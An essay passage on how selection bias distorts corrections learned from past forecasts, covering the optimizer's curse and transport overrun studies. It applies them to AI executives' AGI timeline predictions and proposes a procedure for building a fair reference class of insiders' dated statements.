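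With enough cases, an outsider could check whether a feature of past technologies is related to delay. Suppose the median delay ratio is 2 for technologies that needed new factories and 1.2 for those that did not. That would be a good reason to leave out the first group when judging a technology that needs no new factory. If both medians were 1.5, leaving it out would only make the class smaller. But anyone who tries enough features will find one that seems to matter. If someone tests ten irrelevant features independently at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent.

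Lovallo advises companies to have everyone, including the most senior decision maker, agree on the cases before seeing the answer. This is difficult with famous technologies such as fusion, which everybody already knows is late. It would be easier with less familiar ones, especially if the person choosing them saw only descriptions without names or dates.

An AI executive who calls AGI unprecedented still needs a reason to reject every comparison with earlier technologies. Forecasts based on precedent can miss outcomes more extreme than any on record, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept. But a delay ratio measures how well people predicted a date, and the builders of an unprecedented technology may be as optimistic as earlier builders were. To justify an exemption, the executive would have to identify something different about the forecast itself, such as a reliable trend behind it, and show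 that earlier insiders with the same advantage were more often on time.

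## What goes wrong when a correction is learned from selected cases

After choosing a reference class, an outsider uses its typical delay ratio to correct a new predicted date. But the technologies in the class usually got funding because somebody liked their estimates, and that selection alone can make honest estimates look too optimistic.

In a hypothetical set of twenty proposals for new technologies, each technology would take 10 years. The engineers make honest errors, estimating 8 years for half of the proposals and 12 for the other half, so their average estimate is exactly right. A funder backs only the ten proposals with 8-year estimates. All ten take 10 years, so the record shows a delay ratio of 1.25 for each. Multiplying another 8-year estimate by 1.25 gives the right answer, but multiplying one of the rejected 12-year estimates by 1.25 gives 15 years, although that technology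 would also have taken 10.

### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose someone picks the option with the highest estimated value. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. The gap between estimate and true value (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. If the estimates are unbiased, this gap averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

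The optimizer's curse gets worse with the number of options, as it does for founders choosing a field. It weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported from a simulation that contained an error. In their 2007 correction, the average disappointment from choosing among three options is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates when the options are equally good, 0.54 when each is one standard deviation better than the next, and 0.21 when each is two standard deviations better. In the middle case, the chooser is disappointed on average despite picking the best option 73 percent of the time.

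Errors that all the estimates share also weaken the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each is as likely to be estimated too high as too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the chooser picks it. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with what one expected beforehand, much as Kahneman and Tversky's formula does. Ben-Haim points out the difficulty that somebody has to supply the probabilities.

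### Cost overruns without biased forecasts

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, applied this reasoning to roads and railways. In their model, X is a project's true payoff and Y is the payoff that planners predict. The predictions are noisy but right on average over all proposed projects:

E(Y − X) = 0

Decision makers are more likely to approve a project when Y is higher, though other considerations can sway them too. They learn X only for the projects they approve. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove four results:

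- Predicted payoffs exceed true payoffs, on average, among approved projects.
- A stricter threshold for approval makes this gap larger.
- If the noise simply adds to the true payoff, the gap is smaller for projects with high true payoffs.
- Approved projects still do better on average than projects picked at random, provided that predictions rise with true payoffs.

Researchers who have data only on finished projects can test for the pattern in the third result. Finding it would be evidence of selection but would not rule out deception, because the pattern would still be there if promoters had exaggerated every project by the same amount.

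To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones and added random errors to produce the estimates a planner would see. The simulated planner then chose the 100 projects with the highest ratios of estimated benefits to estimated costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the chosen projects cost about 15 percent more than estimated on average, and the planner had overestimated their benefits by a similar amount. With a standard deviation of 50 percent, both figures were around 30 percent.

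Tougher competition made the errors larger. When the planner could choose only a tenth of a bigger pool, and estimates had a standard deviation of 40 percent, costs overran by almost 40 percent. Average overruns in 21 studies of real projects ranged from zero to 50 percent, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size. Eliasson and Fosgerau could not determine whether it did, because they had no data on the errors in estimates for projects that were never built.

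### Delusion and deception

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns to delusion (planners' sincere optimism) and deception (forecasts that promoters slant to win approval). He argued that honest errors would average out near zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that this holds across all proposed projects but not among the approved ones, so even a large database of finished projects can't support the argument. They say they have refuted his argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

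The error from selection shrinks only if estimates become more precise or competition eases. Neither has to happen, so Flyvbjerg's observation that forecasts have not improved over the decades does not settle the question either.

His comparison of rail and road projects is better evidence of deception. Slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of error only for rail, and selection would not lead anyone to state that cause. But the tougher competition for rail money also makes selection stricter, which would add to rail overruns even if every forecaster were honest.

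A later study uses findings from behavioral science to defend the bias explanation. According to ENR's *Study*, the researchers cite evidence that planners repeatedly underestimate the importance of geology, prices and changes in scope, and conclude that the problem "is not error but bias". Yet in about 20 percent of cases, benefits exceeded forecasts by more than enough to offset the cost overrun. On Denmark's Great Belt bridge, benefits were 90 percent higher than forecast. Favorable misses that large suggest that the forecasts are very noisy, and selection can distort the record more when forecasts are noisier.

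Other critics reject Flyvbjerg's data as well as his reasoning. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* quotes Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who call his sample unrepresentative and say it is unclear which early estimate he measures overruns from. They find no evidence that delusion and deception are the main causes of overruns, though they accept that both can influence a project's first cost target.

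The cause of past overruns hardly matters when forecasting the next approved railway, as long as that cause is still at work, but it matters a great deal for projects that did not go through the same selection. In the opening example, the rejected 12-year proposals would take 10 years, because the engineers were honest and only the funder's choice made them look optimistic. If all the engineers had instead promised a fifth less time than they needed, the funded projects would have the same delay ratio of 1.25, but a project promised in 12 years would take 15.

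### Swedish projects from first plan to completion

A fuller list of projects helps show where cost overruns arise. Eliasson's *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024) followed 292 projects through Sweden's national investment plans from 2010 to 2022, and compared late estimates with final costs for all 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022. He adjusted the figures for changes in construction prices. Eliasson works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans these projects.

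| Period | Average cost increase | Median cost increase |
|---|---|---|
| First national plan to ready for construction | Almost 60% | About 20% |
| Last plan before the go-ahead to completion | 11% | 4% |
| Go-ahead to completion | 4% | 1% |

Swedish planners look far too optimistic or almost accurate depending on which of their cost estimates is used as the baseline. The government officially makes its final decision at the go-ahead, but it rarely cancels a project that has entered the plan. Eliasson therefore argues that the real decision comes years earlier, when costs are still very uncertain.

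The pattern fits the optimizer's curse. Projects compete for a place in the plan on rough estimates, then pass the later stages almost automatically, so selection has little chance to distort the later estimates. The pattern also fits other explanations, such as planners adding features once a project is in the plan, or landowners and municipalities demanding extras because they know that nobody will cancel it. Eliasson sees no reason for the Transport Administration to understate costs, since its budget doesn't depend on estimates for individual projects, but outside promoters do have a reason. He finds little conclusive evidence for or against optimism as an explanation. Even his list leaves out projects that never entered a plan, so it can't be used to measure how much selection at that first step contributed.

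Eliasson's data also show a problem with correcting by an average. The most common cost change before construction was close to zero, and a minority of projects with very large increases produced most of the average rise. Eliasson infers that early estimates reflect the most likely cost rather than the average cost. Costs rose by less than 50 percent in three quarters of the projects, so a forecaster who added the average increase of almost 60 percent to every early estimate would overshoot in at least three quarters of cases. Similarly, if insiders predict the most likely date for each technology, the technologies could still arrive later than predicted on average, because a few run decades late and hardly any arrive decades early.

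### A manager who learns from her own approvals

Antler and Bachi (2024), in *Naive Calibration*, examine what happens when the person who uses a correction also decides which projects enter the record. In their main example, a manager considers projects that each cost c. Each project's revenue is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Her estimate of the revenue is exactly right with probability p and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the project. Estimates and revenues both average 0.5, so the estimates are unbiased overall.

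The manager knows none of this. She looks up her past projects, finds the average amount by which estimates exceeded revenues, and subtracts that amount, b, from each new estimate. She approves a project if the corrected estimate is at least c. With c = 0.4 and p = 0.5, her correction develops as follows, assuming that she always uses her latest batch of projects:

1. She starts without a correction and approves every estimate of 0.40 or more. These estimates average 0.70 and the revenues average 0.60, so she sets b to 0.10.
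2. She now demands an estimate of 0.50. The approved estimates average 0.75 and the revenues 0.625, so b rises to 0.125.
3. She demands 0.525, finds a gap of 0.131, and raises b again.

The correction stops growing when it equals the gap that it produces:

b = ½(1 − p)(c + b), which gives b = c(1 − p)/(1 + p) ≈ 0.13

Antler and Bachi prove that the correction also settles down if she keeps all her records. She ends up demanding an estimate of 0.53.

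The best rule is to approve every project with an estimate above 0.30. Half of all estimates are random and the average revenue is 0.5, so a project with an estimate of s brings in 0.5s + 0.25 on average, which equals the cost of 0.4 when s is 0.30. The manager turns down every project with an estimate between 0.30 and 0.53, even though these projects would make money on average.

| Rule | Lowest estimate approved | Share of projects approved | Average profit per approved project | Average profit per proposed project |
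|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule | 0.30 | 70% | 0.175 | 0.123 |
| No correction | 0.40 | 60% | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Correction from approved projects | 0.53 | 47% | 0.233 | 0.109 |

Her correction costs her about 11 percent of the profit she could have made, while ignoring her records would have cost about 2 percent. She is unlikely to notice, because the projects she approves earn more on average than those approved under either of the other rules, and she never sees how the profitable projects she rejects would have turned out.

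This happens because the manager has no records of rejected projects and subtracts the same amount from every estimate. With complete records, she would have found an average gap of zero. She could also have found the best rule from approved projects alone by fitting a straight line to their estimates and revenues, because the true relationship in this example is a straight line. A fitted line would still make her too strict if the true relationship curved upward, and would make her too lenient if it curved downward.

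Antler and Bachi show that corrected estimates are also too low on average when the correction is a ratio, like the delay ratios outsiders use. In the example, the manager would multiply each estimate by about 0.84 and demand an estimate of 0.48.

A flawed correction can still be better than none. In another of Antler and Bachi's examples, revenues and errors both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each project costs 1. The best rule is to accept a project only if its estimated revenue is at least 2. The manager's correction leads her to require 2.34, which is too strict, but she does better than someone who trusts the estimates and requires only 1. The result differs from the main example because the average project here loses money, so estimates close to the cost tend to be too high. In the main example the average project is worth its cost,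 and such estimates tend to be too low.

Antler and Bachi apply their result to reference class forecasting. They warn that if a project's expected cost affects whether it goes ahead, raising new cost forecasts in line with past overruns may make them too high. Officials may then give up projects that would have benefited society.

### Why Jehiel's investors become too optimistic

Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, reached the opposite result from a similar starting point. In his model, people who learn only from implemented projects invest too much.

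He illustrates it with businesses that are equally likely to be good or poor. A good one brings in 100, a poor one brings in nothing, and either costs 60 to open. A good business is equally likely to make a favorable or a middling impression on an investor, and a poor one is equally likely to make a middling or an unfavorable impression. Half of the businesses that look middling are good, so such a business brings in 50 on average and is not worth opening.

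A newcomer who doesn't know these odds studies the businesses that already exist. If experienced investors opened them, they are all good, because those investors went ahead only when their impression was favorable. But the newcomer judges businesses by different features, and half of these look middling to him. He concludes that businesses that look middling to him always succeed, and opens one.

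If every investor learns this way, they also open some poor businesses, and the apparent value of a middling one falls from 100 to about 67. That is still more than the cost, so they keep making the mistake. Skilled predecessors make the mistake worse because their record contains fewer failures, although they help in Antler and Bachi's model. There, the correction in the main example would be 0.075 instead of 0.13 if every project on record came from managers who used the best rule.

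The two models differ in what the record contains. Antler and Bachi's manager can see the estimate that got each project approved. Those estimates tended to be too high, so the results look disappointing. Jehiel's newcomer sees the results without the impressions that persuaded earlier investors. He matches the results with his own impressions and doesn't realize that the earlier investors had better reasons to go ahead. If all investors noticed the same features, his excess optimism would disappear.

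A delay ratio can't be calculated without the original promise, so an outsider who uses one is closer to Antler and Bachi's manager. Someone who argues that doubtful-looking technologies often succeed but cites only those that companies went on to build is closer to Jehiel's newcomer.

### An experiment on noticing selection

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, tested whether people allow for this kind of selection. In a Berlin laboratory, 192 participants could invest €1 in a project that paid €3.40 if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. They saw one die and knew the rules, so they could have worked out that investing pays off on average only when it showed a 9 or a 10, which are 20 percent of the possible numbers. They could also look at the results of past projects, sorted by the number on the visible die.

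| Past projects that participants saw | Share of numbers on which they invested | Prediction if they ignored selection |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 28% | 20% |
| Only projects that others chose after seeing a different die | 36% | 50% |
| The same, but one of the others was a computer that saw all three dice | 42% | 58% |
| Only projects that others chose after seeing the same die | 29% | 20% |

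The figures cover the last five of twenty rounds. Participants invested too often even with complete data, perhaps because they enjoyed investing. Selected data raised the investment rate by a further 8 percentage points, and by 14 when a perfectly informed computer had made some of the choices. The increase disappeared when everyone had seen the same die, as Jehiel's model predicts. The increase was well short of the 30 points that complete neglect of selection would have caused.

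In a simpler online experiment, people came closer to ignoring the selection completely. Each participant made one set of investment decisions and also chose among lotteries with stated odds. One set of lotteries used the true odds, and another used the odds that the selected data suggested. Barron and colleagues scored each person on a scale where 1 meant acting on the true odds and 0 meant acting on the misleading ones. The average was −0.09 in the main version and 0.26 in a version where the dice had to add up to only 17. People did better when a project involved two dice instead of three, but many still neglected the selection.

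The participants knew exactly how their data had been produced, which people reading about old technology predictions seldom know. But the experiments tested only the excess optimism in Jehiel's model, so they do not show how often people overcorrect as Antler and Bachi's manager does.

### What this implies for technology dates

None of these papers studies predicted arrival dates, so applying their results to dates is an inference. Most dates on record come from technologies that insiders promoted heavily, often while competing with rivals for the same money. If predicting early arrival helped them win it, the delay ratios for these technologies include an optimizer's curse on top of any real optimism.

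Suppose that technologies of a certain kind take 10 years on average, and that half of any difference between an insider's promise and 10 years is noise. A technology promised in 4 years will take 7 on average, and one promised in 6 will take 8. If only these two kinds of promise attract funding, in equal numbers, the technologies on record will take 1.5 times as long as promised overall.

| Promise | Average time it really takes | Promise multiplied by 1.5 |
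|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7 years | 6 years |
| 6 years | 8 years | 9 years |
| 12 years | 11 years | 18 years |

The ratio is right on average for new technologies that insiders promote in the same way, but it corrects the boldest promises too little and the milder ones too much. If insiders promise a technology in 12 years without having to compete for money, the ratio adds six years, although the right answer is 11 years. A straight line through the two promoted cases would have given 11 years, but only because the relationship in this example is linear.

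Dates that AI executives give while raising money are selected in much the same way as earlier founders' dates were, so the delay ratio from those founders should fit them fairly well. The same ratio may overcorrect a laboratory's internal planning date or the median date in a survey of researchers, since those dates didn't have to be early to be funded or recorded. It would fit them only if insiders and researchers were all too optimistic to the same degree. Checking that would require the dates that people gave for technologies nobody funded.

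Widespread use of a correction could also change the record it came from. If investors back only technologies they expect within ten years, and start doubling every promised wait, they will fund only promises of five years or less. Those promises are the most likely to be too short, so the next delay ratio will probably be higher, and investors who trust it will demand even shorter waits.

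## How a fair reference class for AI executives' dates could be built

Many lists of technology predictions start from well-known predictions, and some start from failed ones. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) contains 44 statements by 30 people, all of them misses. It includes David Levy, who won a bet on computer chess that came due in 1978, because he later extended the bet and lost.

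A fairer reference class would start from technologies and people, and look for predictions only afterward. Another team could repeat this procedure:

1. Choose the technologies from sources written before anyone knew how they would turn out.
2. For each technology, list every person who held a defined role on a defined date, including at companies that later failed.
3. Search a fixed archive for all of each person's dated statements. Record reverse predictions and silence as well as promises.
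4. Code the wording and milestone of each statement without knowing the outcome.
5. Publish the lists, the codes and the scoring rules.
6. Have a separate team find out when each technology reached its milestone, if it ever did.
7. Calculate delay ratios, grouping statements by person and technology and keeping open cases.

For the first step, the team could use magazines' yearly lists of emerging technologies or governments' lists of research priorities. It might list every technology that a few such sources described in 1990, 2000 and 2010 as not yet on sale, then draw forty at random. Some would be technologies that nobody discusses now, because they arrived quietly or because their builders gave up. The sources would still favor technologies that attracted attention at the time, but AGI attracts attention too.

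The team must define each role by criteria that do not depend on later fame, such as "chief executive or head of research, on January 1, 2000, of any company that had raised at least $5 million for the technology." A definition like "leading figures in the field" would let the team pick people who became prominent afterward. The names should come from directories, company filings and conference programs of the time, since later histories tend to omit failed companies. A commenter on jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* proposed collecting every prediction by about 100 top AI influencers. That would keep the list of people fixed, but some of them may be influential because their earlier predictions came true.

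It is better to sample predictions on several dates than on one, because forecasters may keep predicting the same wait. Someone who always says "six years" will look accurate if asked six years before the technology arrives. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the answers that AI researchers gave to the same questions in 2016 and 2022. Over those six years, the typical predicted date moved three years later.

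The team should use the same search terms and spend the same time on every person, or it will find more statements by famous people. It should also count the people for whom it finds nothing. If, for example, it finds dates from 150 of 400 insiders, only reverse predictions from 30 and nothing from 220, the delay ratios describe only the 150. If a much larger share of today's AI executives give dates, the earlier insiders who gave dates were a more selected group, and their errors may be a poor guide to the executives' errors.

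Coders need to decide what a statement predicted before they see what happened. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew. Hinton's prediction may well have been wrong, but it was about how well software would perform, which employment figures don't measure. Hospitals may have other reasons to keep hiring radiologists.

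Hiding the outcome from coders is difficult when the technology is famous. The team can remove the names of people and companies and replace the technology's name with a neutral word, but some coders will still guess what it is. AI Forecast Ledger labels its verdicts as verified blind by two AI models. Such models would be poor blind coders of historical statements because their training data includes many of the outcomes.

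A case should also stay in the record after its deadline passes. The State of AI Report (2026) never edits the wording of a prediction and publishes a reason for each verdict, and a new team should copy both practices. But the report grades each prediction only once, after a year. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. The 2019 edition graded this a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. A reference class should count this as a one-year prediction with a delay ratio of up to 4. The Kaplan–Meier method can include predictions that still haven't come true as open cases.

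### Estimating what the searches missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. The share of marked animals in the second group shows roughly what share of the population they caught the first time. Two researchers can do the same with predictions if they search independently. If one finds n₁ statements, the other finds n₂, and m statements turn up in both searches, the estimated total is

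N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The researchers should calculate this separately for late and on-time predictions, as in this invented example.

| | First search | Second search | In both | In at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late predictions | 40 | 35 | 28 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| On-time predictions | 20 | 15 | 6 | 29 | 50 | 21 |

Of the 76 predictions found, 62 percent were late, but an estimated 50 percent of all predictions were late. Combining the two rows before calculating would have given a total of only 88 and left out half of the missing predictions.

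Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. If the two searches had shared four on-time predictions instead of six, the estimated total would be 75 instead of 50. The formula also assumes that finding a statement in one search does not make it more likely to appear in the other. Suppose 40 famous statements each have a 90 percent chance of turning up in each search, and 60 obscure ones each have a 20 percent chance. Each search will find about 48 statements, with about 35 in common. The formula then gives a total of 66, so the researchers will think they have missed about five statements when they have missed 39. Since some statements are nearly always easier to find than others, the estimated number of missing statements is usually too low. The estimate also can't include statements that neither archive kept.

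The team should therefore also work out how many forgotten on-time predictions would overturn its result. In the example, 19 would put on-time predictions in the majority. The capture–recapture estimate is 21 missing on-time predictions and three missing late ones, which would make the two groups equal. The team therefore should not claim that most predictions were late, but it could safely claim that at least a quarter were, since overturning that would take more than 112 forgotten on-time predictions.

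### Applying the class to one date

In 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* listed Hassabis as giving about a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030, a forecast roughly four years ahead.

Suppose the procedure produced a class with quartile delay ratios of 1, 2 and 5, meaning that a quarter of the technologies arrived within the promised time, half within twice that time and three quarters within five times. Suppose also that the team had defined a second class in advance, containing only technologies that companies delivered mainly as software, and that its quartiles were 0.75, 1.25 and 2.

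| Share of technologies that had arrived | All technologies | Software only |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2030 | 2029 |
| Half | 2034 | 2031 |
| Three quarters | 2046 | 2034 |

The medians differ by three years, but the upper quartiles differ by twelve. The chance of AGI by 2034 is 50 percent in the first class and 75 percent in the second. An outsider with no evidence for preferring one class should report both results. Because the team defined both classes before seeing any delay ratios, neither side could have chosen its class for the date it produced.

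The dates also depend on which statement is used. According to another report from 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Using three years instead of four changes the dates for the first class to 2029, 2032 and 2041. The class should contain the same kind of statement as the one under review, so that it doesn't mix firm deadlines with 50 percent dates. Founders' optimism needs no further adjustment, because the earlier insiders' errors already include it.

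The forecast also changes as time passes. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the quarter of technologies that were on time drop out of the first class. Of the rest, a third arrived within twice the promised time and two thirds within five times. The chance of AGI by 2034 therefore falls from 50 percent to 33 percent, and by 2046 from 75 percent to 67 percent. A missed date would move the forecast later, but it would not show that AGI is far away.

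### Existing records that come close

No existing record follows this procedure for insiders. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. But several projects have fixed their questions before the outcomes were known and kept every answer.

In the 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing good Python code. Levermore (2023) scored their median answers in February 2023. He judged that AI could do ten of the tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. He also tested how correcting all their dates by the same factor would have affected their accuracy. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given to an event and the outcome,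 counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

| Change to the researchers' predicted waits | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 0.27 |
| Multiplied by 1.2 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| Divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |

An outsider who distrusted the researchers and lengthened every predicted wait by 50% would have made their forecasts less accurate. Levermore cautions that his verdicts were partly subjective and that accuracy on near-term tasks may be weak evidence of accuracy on long-term dates. Alexander graded the same 32 tasks separately and reached the same verdict on all but one, high-school history essays. By his count, the researchers' forecasts were too early for six tasks and too late for six.

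These results were reassuring partly because the longest-range predictions were still unresolved. In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to prove new theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals by 2066. AI had done so by late 2026, after about a fifth of the expected wait. A scorer who stopped in 2023 would have missed one of the survey's largest errors.

The forecasts in the 2022 repeat of the survey looked much worse. Alexander found that AI had reached nine milestones earlier than the researchers expected and none later. None could have been later, because the earliest date in the new answers was 2024, which had not yet come. But the researchers were wrong about the milestones that came early. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

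Metaculus ran a prize tournament on AI progress with 111 questions, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias toward fast or slow progress, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports a similar result from about a million questions on four platforms, where forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some important areas. A reference class should therefore give separate results for different kinds of milestone.

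The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, held a tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Participants had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6 percent. But both groups overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

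The participants made both errors in the same year under the same rules. A correction learned from their climate forecasts would have moved their AI forecasts in the wrong direction. This is the best evidence against applying one delay ratio to every technology, although the four AI results probably share a cause and so are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be. The tournament also gives little support for using short-term accuracy to choose whom to trust about the distant future, because participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

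Most of the 421 participants in a 2025 AI Digest survey were recruited through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected AI that could do every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Participants who expected such AI by 2030 forecast the coming year about as accurately as those who expected it later.

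LEAP has the most recent dates for AGI. In April and May 2026, it asked its panelists whether most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and if so, when. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that most panelists would agree by then. Assuming they would, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about risks instead.

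A collector who recorded 2050 as the experts' median date would leave out the 20 percent chance that the event does not happen this century. For someone who gave the median answer to every question, the overall probability would reach 50 percent only when the probability conditional on the event happening this century was 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). That point falls between 2050 and the experts' upper quartile of 2065.

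The panel has also sometimes been too cautious. In late 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that 33 percent was only five of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it looked.

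| Record | Filters it largely avoids | Why it does not cover executives |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey | Speaking, recording, memory | Participants were researchers with conference papers |
| Metaculus tournament | Recording, memory | Volunteers took part, and the scored forecast combines their answers |
| 2022 tournament | Recording, memory; for superforecasters, also becoming an insider | Organizers recruited good forecasters and subject experts |
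| AI Digest survey | Recording, memory | Most participants were junior and chose to take part |
| LEAP | Speaking, recording, memory | Results describe groups, not the public dates of named executives |
| State of AI Report | Recording, memory | Its authors choose their own questions and look one year ahead |

All six also make scoring less arbitrary by fixing the questions early. But even a survey of chief executives would not be enough, because an outsider judging Hassabis's date needs to know how far off dates are when insiders choose to announce them.

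### Objections to the procedure

The reference class would probably contain few independent cases. Insiders working on the same technology are predicting the same arrival date, so their errors are correlated. If 200 insiders are spread evenly over ten technologies, and errors within a technology have a correlation of 0.5, their predictions provide about as much information as 19 independent cases.

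With 20 independent cases, a 95 percent confidence interval for the median runs from the sixth-lowest delay ratio to the fifteenth-lowest, which is almost the whole distance between the quartiles. In the first invented class, the median date for a four-year promise could lie almost anywhere between 2030 and 2046. With 100 independent cases, the interval would be much narrower, running from the 40th-lowest ratio to the 61st. The team should therefore look for more technologies before looking for more people in each.

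Incentives may also have changed. AI executives are raising far more money than most earlier founders did, which may give them more reason to name early dates. They may also hedge more if they know that someone is tracking their predictions. The team can check whether incentives mattered in the past by comparing dates that the same insiders gave during and between fundraising rounds. If the delay ratios are similar, the larger sums raised today are a weaker reason to reject the class. If insiders missed the dates they gave during fundraising by much more, the outsider should use only those cases for an executive who is raising money now.

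The lack of an agreed arrival date for AGI is harder to fix, because the date depends on how AGI is defined. Sarma and colleagues point out that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for AI that could outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. A team can score an executive's date only against the definition that executive used, and some executives give none.

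Forecasters have tried several ways to settle whether AGI exists. LEAP relies on a majority of its panel. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, and separately asked when AI would pass a fixed set of tests. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters saw a 20.5 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm this by 2050. In a follow-up survey that defined AGI in economic terms, they gave it only a 13 percent chance by 2070. Their answers seem to have depended heavily on how the question would be settled, though the follow-up also had more respondents and offered no reward for accuracy.

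Relying on a panel can also confuse readers. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal pointed out that LEAP had misreported one of its questions. Participants had predicted how the panel would later judge AI progress, not the chance of the progress itself. LEAP corrected the wording but said that its main findings still held.

Earlier technologies have uncertain arrival dates too. Self-driving cars could be said to arrive when a company first carries passengers without a safety driver, or when people in most cities can use one. If an insider promised them in five years and the two events took eight and twenty years, the delay ratios are 1.6 and 4. The team should calculate both ratios wherever a statement leaves the milestone open. If both definitions lead to similar corrections across the class, the dispute about definitions matters less.

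Earlier insiders also had private information, and their delay ratios already reflect whatever accuracy it gave them. Seeing systems that outsiders have not seen would therefore set AI executives apart only if it told them more about AGI than earlier founders knew about their own technologies. The team could also collect outsiders' dates for every technology in the class to see whether insiders were more accurate, and could check whether any advantage extends beyond promises of a year or two.

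LEAP offers some evidence from AI itself. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel includes technical staff at leading AI companies, yet most of its forecasts fell far short of what company leaders have said. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between industry professionals and other experts. If working in the industry gave people strong private evidence of early AGI, their forecasts would probably differ. But the most revealing information may reach only a few people at each company, and the panel has itself made underestimates, so its caution doesn't prove that the leaders are wrong.

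### What a small class could still show

A class of 20 independent technologies could rule out some common claims about insiders' dates, though it could not give a precise date for AGI. If five of the 20 arrived on time, the true share would probably be between 9 and 49 percent, which would rule out both an outsider's claim that insiders' dates never come true and an executive's claim that they usually do. If none arrived on time, the true share would probably be below 14 percent.

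Researchers could also use the class to test whether promises to deliver in less than five years miss by a larger ratio than promises with longer timelines, and to measure how often insiders promised something that never arrived. They could do both without agreeing on what AGI means.

A team could start the same kind of record for AI without waiting for AGI. jessicata's collection already contains dated statements from 2025 by Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, but it is a convenience sample. The team would instead list the head of every AI company above a set level of funding on January 1, 2027, and record what each says, or declines to say, about milestones due in the next few years. Some of those companies will close before the milestones come due, but their leaders will stay on the list.
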